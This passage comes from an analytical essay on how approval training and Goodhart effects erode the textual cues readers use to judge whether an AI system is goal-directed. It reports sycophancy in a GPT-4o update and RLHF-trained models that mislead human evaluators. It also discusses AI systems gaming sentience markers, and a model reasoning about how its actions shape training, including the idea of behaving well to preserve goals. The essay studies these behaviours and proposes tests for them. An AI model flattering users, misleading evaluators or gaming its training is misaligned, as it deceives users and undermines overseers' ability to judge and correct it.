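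OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

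Before the release, the behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users then complained that the model was fawning. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

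The ratings had favoured the update, and the backlash came only after training and the user tests. The behaviour stopped because of a decision by the company, which also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

The episode is only partial evidence for the extremal mechanism. A thumbs-up is often a useful sign of a good answer, but it became a worse guide once OpenAI gave it more influence, as one would expect if the relation between approval and quality changes at high levels of agreement. But OpenAI published no measurements of quality at different levels of agreement, so the new signal may have rewarded flattery all along.

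The evidence on agency is weaker still, because OpenAI did not measure whether the update changed the model's goal-directedness or users' impressions of its goals. The case shows that a developer can release an exaggerated display after favourable tests and withdraw it within days when users object. Users might never object to a misleading statement of purpose such as "I want to get this right", because it is polite and a user who never checks the total won't know that the statement is misleading.

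### Finding the bend and measuring again

Researchers can detect an extremal failure by plotting measured goal-directedness against the strength of the cue. Replies in the familiar range will still follow the original trend, as they would under regression alone, but beyond some level the relation flattens, reverses or jumps. When the failure involves a combination of cues, the slope for one cue depends on another. For example, a vividly expressed wish might predict further effort in replies from systems that persist between conversations, but not in replies from other systems.

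The range-restriction correction can't repair this, because it assumes a linear relationship. Developers can limit the damage by selecting less strongly. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilization, choosing at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options instead of always taking the best. If a reader's estimates for the trusted replies are wrong by 0.05 points on average, the average error can be at most 0.5 points in the top 10% and 5 points in the top 1%. The method requires a set of replies whose average error is already known.

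The more direct remedy is to measure validity again in the new range. This can take little data once there are replies in that range. In the curved example, about 20 replies spread evenly between 0 and 6 would reveal the bend that takes 26,000 replies to detect between 0 and 1.

Researchers should sample replies that the current model writes. Brunswik objected to experiments that vary every cue independently, because some combinations are "incompatible in nature", and he left two of the nine possible nose shapes out of his schematic faces. Rewriting replies to add or remove a stated plan can show what raters reward, but it can also create combinations that the assistant never produces. For the expenses assistant, researchers would record how strongly its real replies display purpose and whether the promised checks follow. Researchers should also observe the behaviour in a separate conversation,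 as Kocielnik and colleagues recommend for safety tests, for example by returning the next day with the same unfinished column. They would need to repeat the measurements after any further training that changes the range or combination of cues.

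## Cues produced without their usual cause: the causal mechanism

A stated plan can lose its validity as a cue to agency if something starts producing plans for a reason unrelated to having a goal, even if every plan is no more ambitious than the ones people write.

### Observing a cue and producing it

When a bookkeeper writes "First I will check the data", it is usually because she intends to. A causal graph, which shows causes and effects as points joined by arrows, would have an arrow from her intention to the sentence. A reader can reason backwards along that arrow, from the sentence to its likely cause. But if her manager adds the sentence to her message, this does not give her the intention.

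*Goodhart Taxonomy* traces causal Goodhart to a proxy that correlates with the goal without causing it. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie for the principle that one cannot answer questions about interventions from correlations alone. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a model that learns from causally connected data without accounting for those connections can end up with a proxy misaligned with the true goal.

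*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to reward length itself. If it does, optimization produces longer answers that are no better.

Approval training can do the same to stated plans by adding a second arrow to the causal graph, from the raters' response to the sentence that states the plan. Best-of-n selection can't add this arrow, but reinforcement learning can. A reader then has two possible explanations for each stated plan, and the wording doesn't show which is right.

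### How quickly the evidence weakens

Suppose that half of a set of AI systems are goal-directed. Of these, 80% state a plan, compared with 20% of the others, so a stated plan favours goal-directedness by 4 to 1. Training then makes a share s of all the systems state a plan regardless, while the rest behave as before. The new ratio is:

ratio = [s + 0.8 × (1 − s)] / [s + 0.2 × (1 − s)]

| Share s | Goal-directed systems that state a plan | Other systems that state a plan | Ratio | Goal-directed share of those that state a plan |
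|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 28% | 2.9 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

The ratio falls fastest at the start. The first tenth of the systems lowers it by 1.1, and the last tenth by less than 0.1. Plans from systems without goals were rare at first, so a few more change the ratio a lot. An increase from 20% to 28% is proportionally much larger than one from 80% to 82%.

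The most reliable cues are therefore the easiest to weaken. If only 1% of the other systems stated plans, the ratio would start at 80 to 1, but with s at 0.1 it would fall to 7.5 to 1. The ratio can't exceed 1/s, however reliable the cue used to be.

The correlation between stating a plan and being goal-directed falls less abruptly, from 0.60 to 0.54 at s = 0.1 and 0.35 at s = 0.5. The cue keeps some of its value because systems that don't state a plan still have only a 20% chance of being goal-directed, but there are fewer such systems as s rises.

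These numbers are invented, but they match the bookkeepers' announcements. Selection could not lower the 80% in that example, but a second cause can lower it to 50% even if every sentence is ordinary.

### Where training intervenes

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal Goodhart by where someone intervenes. Altering pupils' marks is an intervention on the measure itself, and so is training an assistant to open every reply with a plan regardless of what it does next.

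Someone can also intervene on a middle link in the causal chain. Among people, a goal leads to a plan, and the plan leads to a sentence about it. Training could teach an assistant to draft a detailed plan for every request without making its later steps depend on the draft. The assistant's sentence would then describe a plan it had actually drafted, but that plan would no longer be evidence of a goal.

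The mildest case is an intervention on a shared cause. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, their marks on two tests may both improve, but the correlation between the tests will probably fall because the pupils now differ less in something that affected both. Practice on long tasks could have the same effect on an assistant. Suppose the strength of its stated plans and its goal-directedness each equal thoroughness plus independent noise, and that thoroughness and both noise terms have variance 1. Plans and goal-directedness then correlate at 0.5. If training makes every reply equally and highly thorough, the correlation drops to zero, even though both have risen. Readers can no longer use the plans to tell which replies are more goal-directed, but they are right to expect more goal-directedness from all of them.

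### The mimicry argument

Philosophers have made a related argument about consciousness. It comes from Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, who start from mimicry in biology. The viceroy butterfly resembles the monarch because predators treat the monarch's wing pattern as a sign of poison. In their terms, the monarch is the model, the viceroy is the mimic and the predator is the receiver. The argument has five steps:

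1. In the model, an observable feature normally indicates a hidden one. People who say "hello" normally intend to greet someone.
2. The mimic has a similar observable feature, and the best explanation for this is how receivers respond to the resemblance. A toy says "hello" because children understand the word as a greeting.
3. This explanation works whether or not the mimic has the hidden feature, so the observable feature alone is not enough reason to infer it.
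4. Many AI systems, including large language models, are mimics of this kind. Their text resembles human text for the sake of readers who find it meaningful, and in people such text normally indicates consciousness.
5. Nobody can therefore infer from the text alone that these systems are conscious.

The conclusion is deliberately weak. It allows that a mimic may have the hidden feature, but requires separate evidence for it. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) compares this to a zoo whose keepers care only about displaying something that looks like a zebra. The striped animal could still be a zebra, but its stripes are no longer a good reason to think so, because the keepers might have painted a mule.

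Schwitzgebel and Pober base the fourth step mainly on the first stage of a language model's training, which rewards only similarity to human text. If the texts had been different, the model's output would be different too, even if the world were the same. They think later training strengthens the mimicry when it rewards human-like answers, but makes the system less of a pure mimic when it rewards correct answers or successful action.

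Approval training does not always fit their definition of mimicry, which requires a receiver who responds to a feature because of what it normally indicates. A rater who scores a reply higher because its plan makes it easier to follow, or just longer, isn't treating the plan as a sign of anything hidden. The plan still acquires a second cause, so its validity as a cue falls just as it would under mimicry. The causal mechanism therefore covers more cases than the mimicry argument, and it doesn't require raters to have any view about whether the assistant has goals.

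### Whether the argument applies to goals

Schwitzgebel and Pober question whether goal-seeking behaviour shows that a system is conscious, but they do not apply their argument to goal-seeking itself. They define goal-seeking purely by behaviour, as biologists do when they discuss the goals of bacteria, and allow that current AI systems may be about as sophisticated as people in this respect.

Still, the argument applies well to statements about goals. People who write "I want to get this right" usually want to, but an assistant may write it because human text contains such sentences and raters respond well to them. Neither explanation involves a goal of the assistant's. A reader who knows this has no more reason to infer a goal from the sentence than an intention to greet from the toy's "hello".

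The mimicry argument applies poorly to behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that mimicry requires a gap between the observable feature and the hidden one. Someone who copies another person by holding up three fingers really is holding up three fingers. Similarly, a system that keeps adjusting its behaviour until the total is right, across many different circumstances, really has the kind of organization that defines goal-directedness in the behavioural sense. Representationalists also require the right internal states, so for them a gap remains between behaviour and goal-directedness, and the argument still partly applies.

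The mimicry argument is also easier to overcome for goals than for consciousness. In a blog post, *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), Schwitzgebel adds the premise that any other argument for a mimic's consciousness will be highly contentious for the foreseeable future. The equivalent premise about goals is false, at least if goals are defined by behaviour, because someone who doubts that the assistant will check the data can watch what it does.

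### Replies to the argument

Children also learn to talk by imitation, and adults' approval shapes how they ask for things. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer this objection by arguing that a child's demand for food is normally a direct signal of desire, even though the child learned the words from others. Their answer also limits what the argument can show about an assistant. An assistant may have learned from human text to say that it will check something, and still say so mainly when it is about to check. The origin of the words is a reason to distrust them as a cue, but their validity depends on what now prompts the assistant to use them.

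In a comment on the blog post, Eddy Nahmias raises the possibility of convergent evolution. Training is an evolutionary process that developers don't fully understand, so a system that began by copying the signs of a property might come to have the property by a different route. At some point, developing the property may even be the best way to copy its signs.

Schwitzgebel and Pober accept part of this, but say that it depends on how demanding the receiver is. A mimic only has to be good enough to satisfy its audience, and people are often satisfied with something far from perfect. A more demanding receiver puts more pressure on the mimic, until only a system with the real property would pass. A rater who reads one reply about expenses without adding up the figures puts little pressure on it.

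They also say that the argument would no longer apply to systems trained mainly on real-world success. Schwitzgebel gives AlphaGo as an example of a system that is not a mimic. It improved by playing the board game Go against itself, and it was trained to win, so merely resembling a good player would not have helped. He thinks scepticism about the consciousness of language models is still justified, because learning to predict human text still best explains their human-like output. But different behaviours of the same system can have different explanations. If training has rewarded an assistant for correct totals, its persistence in finding them may have a history like AlphaGo's, while its remarks about wanting to get them right are still mimicry.

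### More human than the humans

Experiments in which people judge whether an author or conversation partner is human show how much changing the cues can change those judgments. The experiments don't measure agency or quality, although people who believe they are talking to a person presumably assume that their partner has goals.

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments with 4,600 participants. The texts were self-descriptions like those on dating, freelance-work and holiday-rental sites, some collected from real sites and others generated by versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly only 50 to 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for good performance nor being told after every answer whether it was right made a difference.

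The participants agreed with each other slightly more than chance would predict, because they shared misleading cues. Family topics and first-person speech seemed human to them, but neither was significantly related to authorship. They were also more likely to attribute texts with grammatical errors to an AI, although such texts were more likely to be human. Nonsensical and repetitive passages were valid cues, and a simple rule based on other people's reports of these two faults identified the source with 58.8% accuracy, better than participants who judged authorship directly.

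Jakesch and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the participants' verdicts, generated many new profiles, and kept the fifth with the highest predicted likelihood of passing as human. Participants judged these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% for human-written profiles. In a pool with equal numbers of human-written profiles and selected AI profiles, only 44% of the "human" verdicts would be correct.

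The researchers selected profiles rather than altering them. But an AI had written every candidate, so selection could strengthen the cues without making any author more human. Weak selection was enough. The classifiers predicted individual verdicts with only about 58% accuracy, and the researchers kept one profile in five, which is far less selective than picking the best of 100.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used different prompts to change the cues that the same model, GPT-4.5, produced. Interrogators chatted by text with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. In one prompt, the researchers told GPT-4.5 to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background. A second prompt added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture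 and uses slang. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 36% of games without the persona and in 73% with it. In a later study with 15-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona 59% of the time.

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a person because the test measures how well each partner fits the interrogator's idea of a human. Only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge and reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes the way a person would.

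Jones and Bergen do not think surface tricks fully explain the result, since the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. The persona may also have changed things other than style, such as how directly the model answered questions. But the model had the same weights and was given the same aim in both prompts, so the large difference in verdicts is poor evidence of a difference in its underlying abilities.

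Adding cues does not always make AI writing pass as human. Participants in *A moral Turing test* still recognized AI-written moral judgements more often than chance after researchers had tried to make the judgements sound more human. The study also suggests that people may find an AI's moral judgements persuasive even if they deny that it is a moral agent. Cues that make an answer seem better may therefore do little to make its author seem like an agent.

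### Cues that are hard to produce without a goal

A system can announce a check in a few words, but finishing a long task despite obstacles requires many choices that lead to the outcome. Suppose the expenses assistant meets ten obstacles on the way to the total, such as a locked file or an amount in the wrong currency, and has four options at each, only one of which works. If it chose at random, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. Training that rewards the correct total will therefore mostly reinforce behaviour organized towards getting it. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly argue that the obvious way to evolve behaviour that reliably looks like the product of long-term memory is to evolve long-term memory.

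Selection on such a cue can also make the criterion, here goal-directedness, more common. If the earlier example has 100 systems and training makes 20 of the 50 without goals goal-directed, the number that state plans rises from 50 to 62. Goal-directed systems are still four times as likely as the others to state a plan, and 90% of the systems that state one are goal-directed. If training instead makes 24% of all systems state plans whether or not they have goals, the number also rises to 62, but only 68% of those systems are goal-directed. Because the increase is the same in both cases, it can't show which kind of training took place.

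Even finishing a task is not conclusive evidence of agency. If the obstacles are the same every time, a system can learn a fixed sequence of steps that fails as soon as an obstacle changes, so testers have to vary the obstacles. A system may also find a way to pass the test without doing the task, which falls under the adversarial mechanism. Raters can reward persistence only if they can see it.

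### Testing for a second cause

A plot of reward against quality may not reveal the causal mechanism, because according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, it should behave much like the regressional kind in such experiments. Researchers could test it more directly by changing only the cue. They could interrupt the assistant at the start of the expenses task, insert a stated plan into half of its unfinished replies, remove any plan from the other half, and let it continue. If stating a plan has no effect on goal-directedness, checks will follow equally often in both groups.

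The opposite result is also possible, because a language model's earlier words are part of the input for its later ones. This may be why stated intentions predicted behaviour only within the same conversation on one of Kocielnik and colleagues' tasks. If so, an inserted plan would make a check more likely, and training an assistant to state plans would make it somewhat more goal-directed, at least until the conversation ended.

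Finding no difference would not prove that training had damaged the cue. A bookkeeper's announcements are good evidence of her intentions, even though adding a sentence to her message wouldn't change what she intends. Researchers also need to compare the assistant before and after training on the same tasks. If plans have become more common but the assistant carries out checks no more often, the causal mechanism has operated. Replies with plans of ordinary strength will then be less goal-directed on average than similar replies were before training, whereas regression alone would not change how goal-directed those replies are.

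Another test is to change the circumstances and see whether the cue changes. Without access to the expenses file, the assistant can't check the data, so if its promises to check are a valid cue, they should become much rarer. If it makes them just as often, something other than the prospect of checking is producing them.

Readers can protect themselves by relying on cues that depend on goal-directedness, such as whether the assistant carries out the check and what it does about missing figures. Unusual situations are especially useful. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, and among the least accurate when they asked about human experiences, which models can easily imitate from their training text. More skilled interrogators may have preferred the unusual strategies, so the comparison doesn't prove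 that the strategies worked.

Developers can also avoid creating the second cause. Jakesch and colleagues suggest training AI systems to do their job while "preserving the validity of intuitive human judgment", for example by giving them a recognizable AI accent. When an assistant announces that it will check something, developers could reward the announcement only if the assistant then does the check.

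## Cues shaped by the judge's own rule: the adversarial mechanism

In the adversarial mechanism, an agency cue fails because readers rely on it. Anyone who knows that people infer a goal from "I want to get this right", and would benefit from that inference, has a reason to say it. Noise, unfamiliar extremes and second causes, by contrast, can weaken a cue even if nobody is trying to fool the reader.

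### What makes a failure adversarial

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the adversary as an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever relies on the proxy. For agency cues, that is the reader. Interpreted strictly, their account also requires the agent to be responding to how the reader judges.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of electricity markets that set prices by a known optimization method. A company that owns power plants can schedule maintenance to move prices in its favour, as Enron legally did, but only because it knows how the market will react.

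Garrabrant's original wording, which *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* repeats, is that optimizing for a proxy gives adversaries an incentive to correlate their own goal with it. He and Manheim later gave a small model of how this can work. Suppose a user pays attention to replies that sound purposeful, and that sounding purposeful equals goal-directedness plus noise. A company wants long conversations, so it favours replies that score high on its own measure:

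company's measure = how much the reply prolongs the conversation × noise

Let all three quantities be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Across all replies, the company's measure is uncorrelated with what the company wants, because the noise is negative as often as it is positive. But the user ignores replies that don't sound purposeful, and this selection makes the company's measure effective. Among the half of replies that sound most purposeful, the noise is mostly positive and the correlation is 0.56. Among the top 1%, the correlation is 0.93.

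Relying on a proxy can also create the adversary, as the bounty on cobras created cobra breeders. Approval training is more like the bounty than like Enron's market, because the ratings shape whatever aims a model ends up with.

### A category defined by agents

The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional and extremal Goodhart are defined statistically, while adversarial Goodhart depends on who is involved. This mismatch makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The post largely accepts the mismatch, because Goodhart's law may not fit any single formalism, but still calls the adversarial category extremely broad.

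The categories overlap. Manheim replied to the post that every multi-agent failure is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. An adversary might add noise to a cue, push it to an extreme or produce it without its usual cause. "Adversarial" therefore describes why a link broke, while the other three terms describe how. The same stated wish can be an example of both causal and adversarial Goodhart.

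The adversarial category is still useful because it changes what a judge should expect after discounting a cue. Manheim observes that people and machines often treat other agents' behaviour as noise, or assume that nobody is working against them. A judge who knows how noisy a cue is can discount it by a fixed amount. But if the error comes from someone watching the judge, the discount gives that person a reason to switch to another cue.

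### Who the adversary could be

A developer that profits from engagement would be the easiest adversary to identify. It wants to keep people talking and can find out which sentences do so, while a user may want to know what the assistant will do. If Meta tuned its experimental Llama 4 Maverick to win votes in Chatbot Arena, it was responding to the judges' rule for choosing between answers. Those judges weren't deciding whether the model had goals, but a company could tune a model to cues to agency in the same way. We can call this adversarial without assuming anything about the model, because the agent is the company.

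The model would be the adversary if it had its own aims and chose its words for their effect on whoever was judging it.

There may also be no adversary, since a sentence can spread during reinforcement learning just because it scored well. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This kind of explanation can account for the spread of stated wishes without referring to what the model wants.

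Several well-meaning agents can also cause a failure together. In one of Manheim's models, each agent raises a metric by an amount that would be harmless on its own, but the combined increase pushes it past the point where it stops tracking the goal. Suppose stronger displays of purpose stop indicating more goal-directedness at a level of 3, and four teams at a company each raise those displays by one point to make the assistant friendlier. The total of 4 exceeds that limit, although no single team's change would have. The GPT-4o update may have failed in a similar way, since OpenAI thought each change looked beneficial on its own.

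### An adversarial model would have a goal

Calling the model adversarial is circular when the criterion is goal-directedness. If someone says the assistant's words don't show that it has goals because it only says these things to win approval, they have already assumed that it has a goal.

An invented example shows what a stated wish can still indicate. Suppose 40 AI systems pursue the goals they state and another 40 have no goals. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second state a wish, a system with a goal is 4 times as likely to state one as a system without. Now add 20 systems that pursue only approval and always state a wish because readers like it. Systems that pursue their stated goals are now only 1.7 times as likely to state a wish as all the others. But systems with any goal are 4.3 times as likely to state one as systems with none, slightly more than before, because the approval-seeking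 systems also have a goal and always state a wish.

When an adversarial model displays wishes, readers can still be right to see an agent, but the display misleads them about the agent's goals. That mistake matters a great deal to someone who needs the model to add up expenses correctly.

A model could also mislead readers by hiding its goals. If the 20 approval-seekers never stated a wish because they expected people to distrust an AI that had wishes, a stated wish would favour the model having some goal by only 2.7 to 1. The adversarial mechanism can therefore conceal agency more easily than fake it.

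Other criteria do not involve this circularity. A system could aim to seem conscious without being conscious, and the best-known argument about gamed cues concerns that kind of case.

### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described the gaming problem in a 2023 *Aeon* essay on sentience, the capacity to feel (reproduced in York University's YFile, 2023). They start with the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who came to believe that the language model LaMDA was sentient after it told him that being turned off would be like death. Reports of fear are good evidence of sentience in people. But LaMDA's training data contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so the same words from LaMDA were no longer evidence.

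Andrews and Birch say a non-sentient system is gaming when it uses human-generated data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it is sentient. Their definition does not require an intention to deceive. They imagine a model that is asked to write an advertisement for a soldering iron and instead complains that it is anxious and miserable, and says it would rather convince the user that it is sentient. Even this would prove little, because their essay would soon be in the training data, and a model could copy the example.

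They also consider a system whose objective is to maximize user satisfaction. If it learned that users are happier when they believe it is a sentient companion, it would have a reason to persuade them of this whether or not it felt anything.

Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*, explains why looking for more signs of sentience doesn't solve the problem. Researchers who study pain in animals look for many different signs, such as tending a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus. An animal could show any one of these without feeling pain, but it is much more likely to show the whole set if it does feel pain. An AI system that has information about the criteria may instead show all the signs because it has the goal of persuading people and information about what persuades them. Birch compares this to a company that learns what consumers take as evidence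 of eco-friendliness and fakes it.

Markers of sentience can lose most of their value as evidence when systems learn to display them. Suppose there are five independent markers, each present in 80% of sentient systems and 20% of others. All five together favour sentience by 1,024 to 1. If a tenth of the non-sentient systems have learned to display the complete set, the ratio drops to about 3.3 to 1. A single marker would then give 2.9 to 1, so the other four add little. The same reasoning applies when someone infers a goal from a wish, a plan and a self-critical remark that all come from the same training.

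Andrews and Birch see no such problem with animals. An octopus does not know which behaviors scientists count as markers of pain and has not learned from human text how to convince them, so if it displays many different markers, the best explanation is that it feels pain.

Gaming without intention is causal Goodhart under the strict definition. Birch's clearest example is a robotic patient at Imperial College London that makes pained expressions when pressed, so that doctors can learn how much force to use. A visitor who doesn't know this may be horrified, but nobody has tried to exploit the visitor's way of judging. The expression has acquired a cause other than pain, as in the mimicry argument. Gaming becomes adversarial when a company or a system produces the markers because of how people will judge them.

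The visitor draws the same false conclusion in both cases, but the outcomes would differ if people changed how they judge. If visitors learned to ignore faces and check for sweating, the robot would go on grimacing, whereas a company determined to persuade them would add sweat.

### More approval without more correct answers

The closest measurement of this kind of failure concerns correctness rather than agency. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval training makes wrong answers harder for people to recognize. They trained two small language models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long texts by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

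The researchers approval-trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments and the other with one that had learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with real evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

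The researchers then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts. Each task had 250 questions.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong outputs approved |
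|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain its figures.

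Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Nor had the evaluators become careless, since they used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the result.

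The experiment does not show that either model was trying to mislead anyone. The developers had not intended the models to mislead, and training could have strengthened whatever persuaded evaluators without the models having any such aim. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had distinguished correct from flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the new models. This fits the idea that unintended misleading differs internally from the deliberately trained kind, but the method's failure is weak evidence that the models were not trying to mislead.

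The result is best classed as causal Goodhart, because something other than correctness raised approval. It still matters for agency cues, because a rater who reads "I will first check the data" for a few seconds has far less evidence than evaluators who could run a program and were judging a property with a known right answer. However, the size of the effect may be quite different for a current assistant, since the models were small, the time limits were short, and the study covered only two tasks.

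*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) suggests how such a failure might get worse. It contrasts a "Goodhart regime", in which a system shifts its effort towards whatever the evaluation covers, with a "Campbell regime", in which it also produces outputs that are harder to evaluate accurately. Better evaluation helps in the first regime, but in the second a capable system may degrade the evaluation faster than people can improve it. This is a conjecture, but Wen and colleagues' results partly fit it, because incorrect programs became harder for people to understand after training.

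### How higher stakes muddle information

Economists have studied how signals change when the people sending them know how others will use them. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people as differing in two ways. Their natural action is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their gaming ability is how easily they can go beyond it. An observer sees only what they actually do, which depends on both.

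A simplified version shows why stakes matter. Suppose some bookkeepers naturally write more thorough plans than others, and some find it easier to make a plan sound thorough. Their manager starts paying for thorough plans. Each extra point of thoroughness earns *s*, and going *x* points beyond one's natural level costs *x*²/(2*g*), where *g* is gaming ability. The cost of the next bit is *x*/*g*, so a bookkeeper stops when this equals *s*. That gives:

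thoroughness of the plan = natural thoroughness + s × gaming ability

If natural thoroughness and gaming ability are independent and vary equally, the plan's correlation with each depends on the stakes:

| Stakes s | Correlation with natural thoroughness | Correlation with gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

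When stakes are high, a thorough plan mostly shows that its writer is good at writing thorough plans. This simplification ignores that a sensible manager would give plans less weight as they became less informative, which would reduce the incentive to embellish them. Frankel and Kartik account for both sides' behavior and still find that signals reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions when stakes are higher or the signals are easier to manipulate.

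Gaming weakens the correlation between how thorough a plan looks and its writer's natural thoroughness because people differ in how well they game. If everyone gamed equally well, embellishment would make every plan look more thorough by the same amount and leave the correlation unchanged. Among AI models, the equivalent would be differences in how easily training can make them produce a cue. A reader comparing two assistants might then learn more about how their developers trained them than about which is more goal-directed. The models don't have to be strategic for this to happen, since the developers can be the ones responding to the stakes.

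The economists also point out that when more people can see an action, it can become less informative to those who could already see it. The bookkeepers' plans may have been good guides for their colleagues until the manager began to read them. Similarly, if a public authority used stated wishes to decide which AI systems count as agents, companies with an interest in the decision would have a reason to change how often their systems state wishes. Ordinary users would then lose whatever information those statements had given them, even though they judged the systems the same way as before.

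### Models that reason about their own training

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart out of its experiments because the models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy strategically. It warned that this could change and that its results might not hold if it did.

Models have since begun to reason about how people evaluate and train them. OpenAI calls one form of this reasoning "metagaming" and observed elaborate examples of it by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities. The reasoning can be wrong. For instance, a model may recognize a safety test but conclude that it rewards following every instruction, when it actually tests whether the model will refuse a dangerous one. An agency cue could therefore change in response to a rule that the model wrongly attributes to the judge.

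Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report a case closer to the strict definition. While reading transcripts from standard tests at Apollo Research, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its present actions might shape future models through training. They had not tried to elicit this, and the test environments did not mention training. The model sometimes took the effect into account when deciding how to act.

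A model whose goals differ from its developers' could use such reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals unchanged, and pursue them afterwards. In the examples Højmark and Newman found, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. The model considers how others will use its behaviour, which is one part of the adversarial mechanism, but there is no sign of conflicting aims. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

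The transcripts don't completely remove the circularity, because written reasoning about one's future is also an agency cue whose validity needs measuring. A model might produce such passages without acting on them. The best check is whether it behaves differently when it has reason to believe that nobody will train on the result. A difference would be evidence of a goal, whatever the model wrote.

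### Changing the rule, and judging by other cues

An adversarial failure differs from other failures because its cues change when the judge's rule changes. Researchers could test for this by giving an assistant the same expenses task under two descriptions of the judge, one who is impressed by stated plans and one who ignores them and looks for self-criticism. If the assistant announces more checks for the first judge and admits more mistakes to the second, but does the same work for both, its cues depend on the judge's rule and not on the work.

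The researchers would have to keep the model's weights fixed, because retraining it on new raters' preferences will shift its cues through selection alone, even if the model has no information about the change. They would also have to describe the judge without seeming to give an order. An assistant told "this judge likes plans" may treat that as a request for a plan, just as an honest bookkeeper would explain more to a manager who asked for explanations. A change in what the assistant says about its work would be suspicious if the work itself stayed the same.

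Readers can best protect themselves by judging by cues that nobody has selected on. Birch recommends looking beneath behaviour for computational features that the system can't game, though he acknowledges that researchers don't yet have reliable enough access to what language models have learned. Andrews and Birch add that nobody knows which features would indicate sentience, but they hope that comparing animals that evolved it independently will reveal what is essential to it. To judge whether a system is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, it is enough to watch what it does in circumstances that training did not reward.

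Those circumstances have to differ enough from the ones in training. Some of the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, even though training had never used those tests. The new tests were apparently too similar to the simple ones that training had rewarded programs for passing. Asking the expenses assistant to announce another plan would have the same weakness. A better test would be to give it a column with a duplicated receipt, or to return a week later with a correction that makes the earlier total wrong.

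Testers also need to keep the results from whoever trains the model. Once a developer uses a test to choose between versions of the assistant, the assistant has been selected partly for passing it, and the testers need a new test.

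## Whether validity falls evenly or only under strong optimization

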